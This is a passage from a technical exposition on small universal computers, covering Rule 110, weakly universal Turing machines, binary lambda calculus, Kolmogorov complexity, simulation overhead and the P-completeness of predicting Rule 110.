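The proof depends on many spacings, and mistakes are easy to make. Cook's first design, in February 1994, used a different spacing to turn moving gliders into stationary ones. He later found that the waste gliders could not get past the ossifiers, because that would require an odd number to equal an even one, and he needed some weeks to fix this. In his 2009 paper, he checks each type of collision and argues by induction that every later collision will have the right spacing. Richard reaches the same result by treating gliders as lines and collisions as points.

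Cook's published recipe seems to contain a small error. It uses one kind of short leader for empty words, but *Self-replication and Computational Universality* reports that the simulation went wrong when its own program placed two of these side by side. The paper adds a second kind for an empty word that follows another empty word. This changes how to write the initial row but doesn't affect Rule 110's universality.

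### Weakly universal Turing machines

A Turing machine is weakly universal if it is universal when one word repeats endlessly to the left of its input and another to the right. It is semi-weakly universal if it needs a repeating word on only one side and the other side is blank. In both cases, the repeating words must be the same for every input.

A repeating word on the tape can reduce the number of rules a machine needs. A blank-tape machine has to remove the marks it makes in its stored program before it can use the program again, and two states of the (15,2) machine are used only for this. Neary and Woods point out that if the program repeats forever on one side, the machine can leave the marked copy behind and move on to a fresh one. Watanabe's machines of the early 1960s already did this, and his (5,4) machine has 18 rules. The smallest semi-weakly universal machine in Neary and Woods's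 2011 survey is their own (4,5) machine, which has 17 rules and simulates cyclic tag systems.

A machine that simulates Rule 110 can be much smaller. The gliders look up and copy the words, so the Turing machine only has to apply an eight-entry rule to a row of cells. Cook, David Eppstein and Wolfram built machines of sizes (2,5), (3,4), (4,3) and (7,2) this way. In *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), Neary and Woods reduced the sizes to (2,4), (3,3) and (6,2).

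This is the (2,4) machine. Its symbols are 0, 1 and marked versions of both, written here as 0′ and 1′. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 0′ | Reads 1′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0′ L 1 | 1′ L 2 | 1′ L 1 | 1′ L 1 |
| 2 | 1′ R 1 | 0′ L 2 | 0 R 2 | 1 R 2 |

Rule 110 updates every cell at once, but a Turing machine can change only one square at a time. The machine therefore simulates each step of Rule 110 by sweeping left and then right over a finite stretch of the tape. It replaces each cell with a marked copy of its new value on the way left, then removes the marks on the way right.

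The table can be so small because, in six of the eight cases, a cell's new value depends only on the cell itself and its right neighbour. The machine has just read the right neighbour, so its state can store that value. The exceptions are 111, which gives 0, and 011, which gives 1. When the machine reads a 1 with another 1 on its right, it writes 0′, which is correct if the next cell is also 1. If the next cell is 0, the machine goes back and corrects it.

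Suppose the machine is moving left over the cells 01110 and is in state 1 at the right-hand end. It changes the last 0 to 0′ and the 1 beside it to 1′, which puts it in state 2. It then changes the next two 1s to 0′. The first of these changes is correct, because that cell had a 1 on each side. The second is wrong, because that cell had a 0 on its left, but the machine can't detect this until it reads the 0. It then writes 1′ over the 0, steps right, changes the 0′ there to 1′, and continues left. The cells now hold 1′1′0′1′0′, which is correct because Rule 110 turns 01110 into 11010 if there are 0s on both sides.

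The background also signals where the machine should turn round. For the plain 14-cell background, the word 0 0 0′ 1 repeats on the left of the tape, and 0 1′ 0′ 0′ 0 1′ repeats on the right, where an unmarked 0 stands for a cell with value 1. The machine turns when it finds 0′ just before a 1 while moving left, or an unmarked 0 while moving right. Each time it turns, it overwrites the signal, so the next sweep goes further.

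The machine does not reach the outer cells until it has updated the inner ones many times, so the tape must hold each outer cell at the value it will have when the sweep first gets there. On the left this is easy for the plain background, because the background moves four cells left at every step and each sweep takes in four more cells. Neary and Woods demonstrated their machines on the plain background. They argued that suitable words also exist for the glider patterns in Cook's proof, because those repeat in space and time too, but they did not write out a full proof.

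The other two machines use the same method. The (3,3) machine has one extra symbol, b. On the way left it writes 1 for a new 0 and b for a new 1, and on the way back it changes these to 0 and 1 respectively. It also has eight rules, because it never reads a b in state 2.

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 L 1 | b L 2 | b L 3 |
| 2 | 0 R 1 | 1 L 2 | none |
| 3 | b L 1 | 0 R 3 | 1 R 3 |

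The (6,2) machine has no extra symbols, so it uses two squares of tape for every cell of Rule 110.

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 L 1 | 1 L 2 |
| 2 | 0 L 6 | 0 L 3 |
| 3 | 0 R 2 | 1 L 3 |
| 4 | 1 R 5 | 0 R 6 |
| 5 | 1 L 4 | 1 R 4 |
| 6 | 1 L 1 | 0 R 4 |

None of the three machines ever halts, so as with Rule 110, an observer has to watch for the pattern that marks the end of the computation. Judging these machines by their rules alone would be misleading, because their repeating words contain the word list of a universal cyclic tag system, correctly spaced ossifiers and the signals for turning. Without these, the eight rules do nothing useful. A blank-tape machine, by comparison, has to fit everything outside its rule table into a finite input.

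### Wolfram's (2,3) machine

Wolfram also proposed an even smaller candidate, with two states, three symbols and six rules:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 R B | 2 L A | 1 L A |
| B | 2 L A | 2 R B | 0 R A |

In May 2007 he offered $25,000 to the first person to prove or disprove that this machine is universal. That October his company, Wolfram Research, announced that Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham, had won with a proof that it is. Martin Davis, a logician on the prize committee, then wrote to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics that, as far as he knew, no committee member had passed judgement on the proof. It seemed to him that the company had made the decision alone.

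In his proof, Smith first defined a chain of intermediate systems, each of which imitates the next, and used them to show that the machine can carry out any cyclic tag system's computation for any finite number of steps. He then extended this to computations of unlimited length, using an infinite starting tape that does not repeat. Since such a tape might contain the results of a computation, he also argued that the procedure for producing it is not universal.

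The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that this was not enough. He argued that Smith's methods must be flawed because they would also make linear bounded automata universal. These are Turing machines that can use only the stretch of tape their input occupies, and Noam Chomsky had shown that they are not universal. Smith replied that someone would have to keep restarting a linear bounded automaton by hand, while his construction makes the (2,3) machine restart without outside help. The proof finally appeared in 2020 in *Complex Systems*, a journal that Wolfram founded.

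Smith's reply seems to deal with Pratt's comparison, because nobody has to intervene once the (2,3) machine is running. But it leaves open whether we should allow a tape whose pattern never repeats. Such a pattern can hold an unlimited amount of information, possibly including the answers to every halting problem, while a repeating pattern holds no more than one copy of its word. The result therefore depends on Smith's argument about how his tape is produced. Anyone who requires a blank or repeating tape can accept every step of his proof and still not call the machine universal. By that standard, the smallest universal machine described here is the (2,4) machine.

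Smith's theorem and Pavlotskaya's unpublished claim about (2,3) machines can both be true. She assumed a blank tape and a table entry reserved for halting, and Wolfram's machine has neither. Neary and Woods write that it is unknown whether all the lower bounds for ordinary machines also hold for weakly universal ones.

### Other small automata

Conway's Game of Life shows that a cellular automaton with two values per cell can be universal without an infinite background. On its square grid, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, John Conway proved in 1982 that Life contains a finite universal computer. The computer uses streams of gliders for logic and stores numbers in the positions of blocks, which gliders can push and pull. Because a block can be any distance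 away, a finite pattern can have unlimited memory. Paul Rendell built a working Turing machine in Life in 2000, although his design needed an infinitely long tape.

Langton's ant is closer to a Turing machine on a two-dimensional tape. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, switches the square's colour, and moves forward one square. In 2002, Anahí Gajardo, Andrés Moreira and Eric Goles proved that the ant can evaluate any logic circuit if someone colours the squares suitably beforehand. They also showed that it can simulate any Turing machine, but for this it needs an infinite prepared pattern, as Rule 110 does.

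A one-dimensional automaton that starts on a blank background can imitate a small Turing machine directly, but it needs more values per cell. Dhar, Lakdawala and colleagues imitated Minsky's (7,4) machine this way in *Universal Cellular Automata and Class 4*. Each cell holds either one of the four tape symbols or one of the seven states with a sign showing whether the head is reading the cell to the left or the right. This makes 4 + 2 × 7 = 18 values, compared with two for Rule 110.

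All of these results concern the ability to simulate Turing machines. A cellular automaton is intrinsically universal if it can simulate every other cellular automaton of the same dimension, using a block of its own cells to represent each cell of the other. This is a stricter requirement because the simulation has to cover the whole infinite grid, rather than just one part of it, and keep neighbouring cells next to each other.

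Reversible automata show that the two kinds of universality differ. Some can simulate any Turing machine, but none can imitate, in this block-by-block sense, the automaton that sets every cell to 0 in one step. If one could, it could start from the code for a repeating pattern that contains some 1s. The coded pattern would keep repeating across the cells with the same period at every step, so it could take only finitely many forms. Because two configurations of a reversible automaton never lead to the same next one, it would eventually return to its starting configuration. That configuration stands for a pattern with 1s in it, but the imitated automaton would have had only 0s since its first step.

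The Game of Life is universal in both senses. In one dimension, Nicolas Ollinger found an intrinsically universal automaton with six values per cell and nearest-neighbour rules. He and Richard later reduced this to four values, the smallest number in Neary and Woods's 2011 survey. Richard described the question of whether Rule 110 is intrinsically universal as open in 2008, and it appears to have still been open in 2025. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* proves that every intrinsically universal automaton supports self-replicating patterns, but lists it as unknown whether Rule 110 does.

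## How many bits the machinery takes

We can compare a Turing machine with a cellular automaton or a computer program by description length, the number of bits it takes to specify a machine or program in a stated format. Counts of states and symbols do not allow this comparison. The universal rule tables described so far take between 8 and about 220 bits, and the shortest interpreters for some programming languages take a little over 200. These numbers depend heavily on the format and on what we include.

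### Rule tables

Picking one item out of M possibilities takes log₂ M bits, because each bit halves the number that remain. For an (m,n) machine, let N = mn be the number of entries in the table. Each entry gives one of n symbols to write, one of two directions and one of m next states, so it has 2N possible forms. There are then (2N)^N possible tables, and specifying one of them takes

N log₂(2N) bits.

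Rogozhin's (4,6) machine has 24 table entries with 48 possible forms each, so it takes about 134 bits (24 × log₂ 48). An elementary cellular automaton such as Rule 110 has eight entries with two possible forms each, so it takes eight bits.

| Rule table | Tape or row outside the input | Entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,18) | blank | 36 | 222 |
| (15,2) | blank | 30 | 177 |
| (7,4) | blank | 28 | 163 |
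| (5,5) | blank | 25 | 141 |
| (4,6) and (6,4) | blank | 24 | 134 |
| (6,2) | repeating | 12 | 55 |
| (3,3) | repeating | 9 | 38 |
| (2,4) | repeating | 8 | 32 |
| Wolfram's (2,3) | not repeating | 6 | 22 |
| Rule 110 | repeating | 8 | 8 |

The formula depends only on the product of states and symbols, which Shannon wanted to minimise. *Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines* (2009) quotes his remark that, within limits, one can exchange symbols for states "without much change in the product". Such an exchange therefore makes little difference to the number of bits.

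The (2,4) machine of Neary and Woods fits its 32 bits exactly. Let 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for the symbols 0, 1, 0′ and 1′. For the direction, 0 means left and 1 means right, and for the next state, 0 means state 1 and 1 means state 2. The whole table is then

1000 1101 1100 1100 1110 1001 0011 0111

where the first group means "write 0′, move left, go to state 1". This works neatly because 4 and 2 are powers of two. The (4,6) machine needs three bits for each symbol if we write its entries separately like this, which raises its total from 134 to 144.

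The formula also assumes that every entry contains a rule. If any entry may instead be a halt, each has 2N + 1 possible forms, which adds about 0.7 bits to the total whatever the size of the machine. The description can be shorter if the number of empty entries is already known. The (4,6) machine has 22 rules and two empty entries, so listing the positions of the empty entries takes 8 bits and the rules take 123, for a total of 131.

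Entries that a machine never uses can contain anything. The (3,3) machine never reads a b in state 2, so 18 different tables behave the same way. If any of them will do, we need about 33 bits instead of 38. Renaming the states also leaves a machine's behaviour unchanged. The (15,2) machine has 14 states besides its starting state, and we can number them in about 87 billion ways. Treating all of these as one machine saves 36 bits, leaving 141. For the (4,6) machine, which has fewer states but more symbols to rename, the saving is only 9 or 10 bits. The count for a single machine can therefore vary by dozens of bits, depending on which tables we treat as the same.

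### Binary lambda calculus

Turing machines are not especially convenient for measuring program size. Tromp (2006) pointed out in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* that their rule tables are irregular, so a universal machine, which has to read another machine's table, is complicated. Roger Penrose constructed one in *The Emperor's New Mind* whose code is 5,495 bits long.

Tromp instead used the lambda calculus, the system Church had used to define computability. Everything in it is a function. An expression, or term, is a variable, a function λx.M (which takes an argument x and returns M), or an application M N (which gives the argument N to the function M). A computation is a series of substitutions in which (λx.M) N becomes M with N in place of x.

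Variable names would waste bits, so Tromp replaces each one with a number that says which enclosing λ it belongs to, counting outwards from 1. The function λx.λy.x becomes λλ2, for example. The code then has only three rules:

| Part of a term | Code |
|---|---|
| Variable number i | i ones, then a zero |
| Function | 00, then the code for its body |
| Application | 01, then the code for the function, then the code for its argument |

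(The 2006 paper numbers variables from 0 and adds an extra one to each, which gives the same bits.)

The string 0000000101101110110 encodes the term λλλ 1 3 2, or λx.λy.λz.z x y with named variables. The three 00s at the start stand for three nested functions. The next four bits, 01 01, stand for an application whose function is itself an application. The rest divides into 10, 1110 and 110, which are variables 1, 3 and 2. The string needs no brackets or spaces because the code for each part shows where that part ends.

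This 19-bit term stores a pair. Given x and y, it returns a function that passes both to whatever z it receives. If z is λx.λy.x, we get the first item, and if z is λx.λy.y, we get the second. Tromp uses these two functions to represent the bits 0 and 1, and represents a string as its first bit paired with the rest. Programs can then read binary input without any additions to the lambda calculus.

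### The self-interpreter

A self-interpreter reads the code of a program in its own language and produces what the program would produce. Tromp's keeps a list of the arguments that the functions it is inside have received, most recent first. What it does next depends on the first two bits:

- 00: decode the term that follows and turn it into a function, which will add its argument to the front of the list.
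- 01: decode the next two terms, give both the same list, and apply the first to the second.
- 10: return the first item in the list.
- 11: drop one of the 1s, decode what remains as a variable, and look one place further along the list.

The interpreter calls itself to decode each part. Functions have no names in the lambda calculus, so it must use a term that applies a function to itself. Tromp saved seven bits by carrying out the first step of that self-application in advance, which shortened the interpreter to 210 bits.

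The 210-bit interpreter passes each decoded program to another function, so it needs that function to be a complete universal machine. Tromp adds one that runs the program on the rest of the input. This function takes 24 bits, and applying the interpreter to it takes two more, so the complete machine has 236 bits.

*Binary Lambda Calculus*, a later description by Tromp last revised in 2024, gives a 232-bit machine. That figure covers the complete machine, while the earlier 210 bits cover only the interpreter. The new machine ends with the same 24-bit function, and removing 26 bits leaves a 206-bit interpreter. The like-for-like improvement is four bits, from 210 to 206 for the interpreter or from 236 to 232 for the complete machine.

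The 232-bit machine seems to be the smallest complete machine so far that reads binary lambda calculus. Justine's web page (2022) lists 170 bits (21.25 bytes) for an implementation of the language in itself, but it also gives the 232-bit figure. The two figures probably count different things, so the lower one can't safely be treated as a new record. Input conventions alone can make a difference of this size. A version of Tromp's machine that reads bytes instead of single bits takes 355 bits.

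### Kolmogorov complexity

Tromp designed his language to measure information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U print x:

K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) distinguishes two main versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In plain complexity, the machine can detect where its input ends, which gives it extra information. In prefix complexity, it must determine the end from the bits it has read so far, so several programs can be sent one after another without separators. In Tromp's language, the plain complexity of x is at most the length of x plus four bits, because the program 0010 (the function λx.x) copies whatever follows it. His corresponding bound for prefix complexity is 338 bits plus the length of a code for x that marks its own end.

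Strings with a pattern can have much shorter programs. Tromp has a 167-bit program that prints an endless sequence showing which numbers are prime, and a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones. The compression programs gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits to encode that string of ones.

Gregory Chaitin had earlier made the theory concrete with a machine based on the programming language LISP, which he describes in *The Limits of Mathematics*. The machine reads a LISP expression from its tape, at eight bits a character, until it reaches an end-of-line character. Then it evaluates the expression, which may read more of the tape as it runs. If the expression tries to read past the end of the tape, the computation fails, so a program cannot use the end of the tape as information. Stay's *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* mentions one other explicit machine of this kind, also by Chaitin,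 with 11 register instructions.

Chaitin's universal machine can be defined in one line of LISP because reading an expression and evaluating it are built-in operations. He measured the length of particular programs for this machine. For example, given a program for x and another for y, a program that runs both and prints the pair is 432 bits longer than the two combined. The expression that runs them has 53 characters and an end-of-line mark, at eight bits each. An earlier version of *The Limits of Mathematics* gives 56 bits instead, because the built-in operations had one-character names and the expression was eight characters long, at seven bits each.

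No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be less than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Chaitin applied the same idea to proofs. If a formal system takes N bits to specify, it cannot prove that any particular object has a complexity of more than N + 4,872 bits, unless it proves something false. The 4,872 bits are the length of a program he wrote and ran that searches the system's theorems for such a claim and returns the object.

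Size records are nearly always upper bounds. Anyone can check that a 206-bit interpreter works, but proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter term. For very small targets, a computer can do this by exhaustive search, and Tromp used such a search to confirm that 35 bits is the minimum for a certain recursion device in a related language. Larger searches run into terms that nobody knows how to analyse. bbchallenge's *Lambda Calculus* lists a 74-bit term as the smallest known "cryptid", a program whose halting seems to depend on a hard mathematical problem. In 2006 Tromp conjectured that his 210-bit interpreter was the smallest possible for any binary form of the lambda calculus, but he has since refuted this with his 206-bit version.

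### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of U, but only to a limited extent. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

for every x. To prove it, we write an interpreter for V in the language U and put it in front of V's shortest program for x. The result is a U program for x, and c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

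Tromp calculated both constants for lambda calculus and combinatory logic, which has no variables and builds everything by applying two fixed functions, S and K. Translating from combinatory logic to lambda calculus adds at most 130 bits, and translating back adds at most 617.

A constant of 617 bits hardly matters for a file of a million bits, but it is larger than a 206-bit interpreter, so the theorem tells us almost nothing about the interpreter's size in another language. We can even make any particular program as short as we like by changing the language, without contradicting the theorem. Given a universal language, we can define a new one in which the program 1 means some chosen program from the old language, and 0 followed by p means p. The new language is still universal, and every other program is only one bit longer. If the chosen program is the self-interpreter, the new language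 has an interpreter of one bit.

Lynn's *Combinator Golf* makes the same point about combinatory logic, where Tromp's self-interpreter has 263 bits. If any basic function were allowed, the interpreter itself could be one, with a one-bit code. Lynn therefore allowed only functions about as simple as S. He chose six and gave the shortest codes to those he used most, which brought the self-interpreter down to 236 bits. Stay went much further with the language Keraia, whose self-interpreter is the six-bit string 111000. It can be this short because the meaning of Keraia's symbol 0 already includes an interpreter.

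An interpreter can also be made smaller by giving it input that needs no parsing. Torben Mogensen's self-interpreter for the lambda calculus, λm.m(λx.x)(λx.x), takes only 16 bits in Tromp's code. Mogensen encodes each program as a lambda term that already has the right structure, instead of as a string of bits.

| Self-interpreter or universal machine | What it reads | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay's Keraia | bits, with an interpreter built into the symbol 0 | 6 |
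| Mogensen's | programs already encoded as lambda terms | 16 |
| Tromp's, without the final function | binary lambda calculus | 206 |
| Lynn's | combinatory logic with six basic functions | 236 |
| Tromp's | combinatory logic with S and K | 263 |
| Mazonka and Cristofani's | Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions | 1,269 |
| Penrose's | Turing machine tables | 5,495 |

These counts are all correct, but none is the number of bits universality takes. Comparisons within one language are still informative. Going from 210 to 206 bits in binary lambda calculus is a real saving because the language and the form of the input stayed the same.

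### What the counts leave out

Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, defends the study of very small programs against the complaint that their sizes are "merely a question of constants". He compares it with the study of the origin of life, where we don't know how small a self-replicating molecule can be, and the answer affects how common we should expect life to be. The defence is fair, but the laws of chemistry are the same for every molecule, so nobody chooses the language in which a molecule's size is measured. We do choose the language for a universal machine, so we have to ask how much that language and its surroundings contribute.

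First, a device has to apply the rules. IOCCC's *2012/tromp* (2012), an entry in a contest for obscure C programs, includes Tromp's 232-bit machine and a program to run it. The program is 650 bytes of C (5,200 bits) and still needs a compiler and a computer. justine's 383-byte interpreter (3,064 bits) runs directly on a common type of processor, but that size doesn't include the processor. Rule 110 likewise needs a row of cells that all read their neighbours correctly and update simultaneously, and its eight bits include none of this.

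The counts also leave out the encoder. The (4,6) machine's encoder has to translate a Turing machine into a 2-tag system, while Penrose's machine directly reads a description of the table of the machine it simulates. This must account for some of the difference between 134 and 5,495 bits.

The counts of eight bits for Rule 110 and 32 bits for the (2,4) machine also omit the repeating background, which stores a word list that is as much a part of the machinery as the rules are.

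None of these counts includes memory, because a rule table's description is the same length whether the tape has a hundred squares or is infinite.

Finally, the program takes bits too. *Program-Size Versus Time Complexity, Speed-Up and Slowdown Phenomena in Small Turing Machines* (2011) explains that a description of an output consists of a machine and the input that makes it produce that output. A small universal machine can shorten the first part, but it can shorten the input only so far. There are 2^n strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits, whichever universal machine we use. The primes have a 167-bit program because they follow a simple rule, but nearly all strings need a program about as long as the string.

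## What small machines cost in time and memory

A universal machine with a short rule table can be very slow. The usual measure is simulation overhead, the number of steps the machine needs, as a function of t, to simulate t steps of an ordinary one-tape Turing machine. Some early small machines, including Watanabe's, had modest overheads. But Minsky's (7,4) machine and the smaller ones that followed it seemed to be exponentially slow, and for about forty years nobody knew whether they had to be.

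### Where the exponential came from

These machines simulate 2-tag systems, and they were slow because of how Cocke and Minsky had made 2-tag systems simulate Turing machines. Their method treats the tape on each side of the head as a binary number and stores it in unary, as a run of that many symbols. Ten binary digits can require a run of 1,023 symbols, and each additional digit roughly doubles the maximum length.

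A Turing machine can fill about t squares in t steps, so the tag system's string can grow to about 2^t symbols. Neary calculates that the tag system then needs about t × 2^t steps, because it must go through the string for each step it imitates. The small Turing machines take roughly the square of the tag system's time, or about t² × 2^(2t) steps. At a billion steps a second, and ignoring constant factors, imitating 20 steps could take five days, and 30 steps could take 33,000 years.

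Storing the tape in binary would avoid this, but tag systems seemed unable to use binary because of what Cook calls the "geometry problem". Apart from the string, a 2-tag system's only memory is whether it is reading the odd-numbered or the even-numbered symbols, which doesn't change during a pass through the string. When the system reads a symbol, it has no record of the one before, so it can't determine which symbols are neighbours. Unary worked because order doesn't matter in a run of identical symbols.

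### How Neary and Woods removed it

Two papers from 2006 solved this problem. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, by Neary and Woods, showed that cyclic tag systems can simulate Turing machines in polynomial time, so the overhead is at most some fixed power of t, the number of steps the Turing machine takes. *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines*, by Woods and Neary, then showed that 2-tag systems can efficiently simulate cyclic tag systems.

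The main difficulty in the second proof is to find the symbol that comes directly after the current one. The 2-tag system does this by repeated halving. Its string includes a counter, which is a supply of a's whose number is a power of two and larger than the number of symbols that follow the current one. In each round, the system crosses off every second remaining symbol and half of the remaining a's. With seven symbols after the current one, it goes like this:

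| Round | Symbols not crossed off | a's left |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 3 5 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The number of a's is now odd for the first time, which the system can detect the way De Mol's Collatz system distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. Only the symbol directly after the current one is left, so a rule can act on that symbol alone. The system then restores the others. A string of length n takes about log n rounds of a few passes each, so the whole procedure takes on the order of n log n steps.

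With this method, a 2-tag system can simulate t steps of a Turing machine in at most about t⁴ log² t steps, where log² t means (log₂ t)². Woods and Neary squared this to get a bound of t⁸ log⁴ t for the small Turing machines, and Neary later lowered that bound to t⁴ log² t.

The speed-up came entirely from a better way of writing programs for Minsky's and Rogozhin's machines, whose rule tables had not changed. The earlier slowness was therefore due to the encoding rather than the machines. Other systems that imitate 2-tag systems became faster in the same way. Neary and Woods mention one example, a network of nine artificial neurons. Its designers, Hava Siegelmann and Maurice Margenstern, had warned readers not to treat it as an efficient computer because tag systems were so slow, but it turned out to be efficient.

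### The overheads compared

The table gives the best known overhead for each group of machines and the time a machine in that group would need to imitate 1,000 steps of the original machine, again ignoring constant factors. It assumes that every machine runs at a billion steps a second, so the original would take a microsecond.

| Machines | What they imitate | Overhead | Time for t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
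| (3,11), (5,7), (6,6), (7,5), (8,4) | Turing machines, directly | t² | a millisecond |
| (2,18), (3,9), (4,6), (7,4) | 2-tag systems | t⁴ log² t | just over a day |
| (5,5), (6,4), (9,3), (15,2) | bi-tag systems | t⁶ | about 32 years |
| (2,4), (3,3), (6,2), with a repeating background | Rule 110 | t⁴ log² t | just over a day |

The machines in the first row come from *Small fast universal Turing machines* (2006), by Neary and Woods. These machines store the imitated machine's current state on the tape, at the position of its head, as a code that is also the address of the next rule. To imitate one step, the universal machine goes back and forth between this position and the rule list, first to find the rule and then to copy it. The number of trips depends on the program, not on t, and each trip covers at most about t squares. Imitating t steps therefore takes about t² steps.

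The constant factors can be large. The (9,3) machine, for example, makes a separate trip for every b in a rule's address, and the addresses get longer as the program gets more rules. The times in the table are therefore useful for comparing how the groups scale, but not for predicting how long a particular program would run.

A small universal machine needs little extra machinery to run faster. By the formula used earlier for rule tables, the (4,6) machine takes 134 bits and the (8,4) machine takes 192. Those 58 extra bits are enough to reduce the known overhead from t⁴ log² t to t².

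All of these overheads are upper bounds. Nobody has proved a matching lower bound for any of the machines, and Neary and Woods expect that useful ones will be hard to prove. We therefore can't conclude that the (15,2) machine is slower than the (8,4) machine. The bound for Rogozhin's machines fell from exponential to t⁸ log⁴ t and then to t⁴ log² t without any change to the machines, and a better encoding might also lower the bound for the (15,2) machine. There may also be small machines with an overhead proportional to t. In *Remarks on the computational complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Woods and Neary suggest moving the whole program along the tape with the imitated head, so that the universal machine never has to cross the rest of the tape, but they expect a small machine of this kind to be difficult to build.

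Some other tiny machines are much slower. A two-counter machine stores only two numbers, which it can raise or lower by one and test for zero. Such machines are universal, but the known methods first turn the tape into numbers, which can be exponentially large. They then pack several of these numbers into one as exponents (2^a × 3^b, for example), which makes the result exponentially larger again. The overhead is therefore doubly exponential. A quantity such as 2^(2^t) exceeds 10^308 when t is 10.

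In 1977 Kleine-Büning and Ottmann used this idea to build a universal machine with two states and three symbols that never writes anything. Its head moves over a two-dimensional tape filled in advance with a repeating pattern of blocks. Each block contains the whole program, laid out as paths for the head to follow. The head's distances from the two edges of the tape, counted in blocks, are the values of the two counters. This machine also has doubly exponential overhead. Other two-dimensional machines with small tables can be much faster. Langton's ant, which amounts to a machine with four states and two symbols, simulates Turing machines in polynomial time.

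### Memory

The t² machines also use little memory, only a constant multiple of the squares that the imitated machine uses. According to Neary and Woods, the other machines can use as many squares as the square root of their running time. For t = 1,000, the imitated machine visits at most about a thousand squares, while the machines that imitate 2-tag systems may use up to about ten million and those that imitate bi-tag systems up to about a billion.

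These small machines need so much room because the tag system's string shrinks at the front and grows at the back. The string gradually moves along the tape, leaving behind used squares that the machine never clears. Woods and Neary ask whether machines this small could run in polynomial time without leaving this "garbage" behind.

### Predicting Rule 110

Rule 110 can imitate Turing machines efficiently, and this bears on whether we can predict what it will do faster than by running it. Suppose we know the values of 2t + 1 neighbouring cells and want the value of the middle one after t steps. We can work out the rows one after another, filling in t² cells. As *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* explains, a parallel computer can fill in all the cells in a row at once, so it needs only about t rounds. A real shortcut would take far fewer, perhaps some fixed power of log t. For a million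 steps, log t is about 20, so a shortcut that took log² t rounds would need only about 400.

The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NC contains those that also have a parallel shortcut of this kind, using a polynomial number of processors. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly in parallel. A shortcut for one P-complete problem would therefore give a shortcut for every problem in P, making P and NC the same class. Most researchers believe that the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

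Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Before that, the simplest one-dimensional, nearest-neighbour automaton known to have this property had four values per cell. Cook's original proof did not establish P-completeness because it translated t steps of a Turing machine into roughly 2^t steps of Rule 110. A shortcut that could predict N steps of Rule 110 in log N rounds would then have needed about t rounds, which is no faster than running the Turing machine, so the proof gave no evidence against such a shortcut.

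The result doesn't rule out smaller savings, such as a method that is ten times faster than direct simulation or one that takes √t rounds. It also concerns the hardest starting rows, and some rows, like the plain background, are easy to predict. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* identifies a few facts about Rule 110 that hold for every starting row. For example, one sequence of cells can appear in the first 12 steps but never afterwards. The paper describes such predictable aspects as trivial.

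Turing completeness alone doesn't rule out a shortcut for computing one of Rule 110's cells, and even P-completeness does so only if P and NC are different. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) is therefore too strong in inferring from Rule 110's Turing completeness that computing a cell requires simulating every step in order.

*The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (Theyssier, 2021) gives examples that show why. In a freezing automaton, the possible values have a fixed order and a cell can only move down it, so a cell with four possible values changes at most three times. For some one-dimensional freezing automata, no algorithm can always tell whether a given cell will ever reach a given value, because these automata can carry out computations of unlimited length. Yet predicting t steps of any one-dimensional freezing automaton is in NC, so there is always a shortcut. The number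 of dimensions matters. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) describes a freezing majority rule whose prediction problem becomes P-complete when the rule is applied along both directions of a grid.

Theyssier also describes the opposite case, an automaton that is efficient but not universal, so neither property implies the other. He takes an automaton whose prediction problem is P-complete and runs it inside a closed zone, where a head sweeps from end to end and shrinks the zone by one cell at each turn. Predicting t steps is still P-complete, but the automaton is not universal because the computation always stops when it runs out of room, and an algorithm can easily work out its entire future.

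### The finite-memory objection

Unlimited computations need unlimited memory, which no physical device has. Even a computer that used every atom in the observable universe, an estimated 10^80, would strictly be a finite automaton, so one could object to calling any real device Turing-complete.

The objection is correct, but the usual reply is that the rules of a universal machine don't depend on how much memory it has. Turing's second example prints longer and longer runs of 1s. On a short tape it soon runs out of room, but with more tape it can continue using the same rules. A finite automaton that did the same job would need a separate state for every situation that could arise, so each length of tape would need its own table. These tables quickly become too large to write down, because each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states, and 266 bits have more states than the universe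 has atoms.

Finite memory also makes the halting problem solvable in principle, because a machine with n bits of memory must halt or repeat a state within 2^n steps. For any ordinary computer, though, the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe, so the method is impractical.

The reply works only for devices whose rules can use more memory. An ordinary thermostat would do nothing with it. For Rule 110 and the machines based on it, someone also has to fill the new memory cells with the right repeating pattern.

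### From universal to usable

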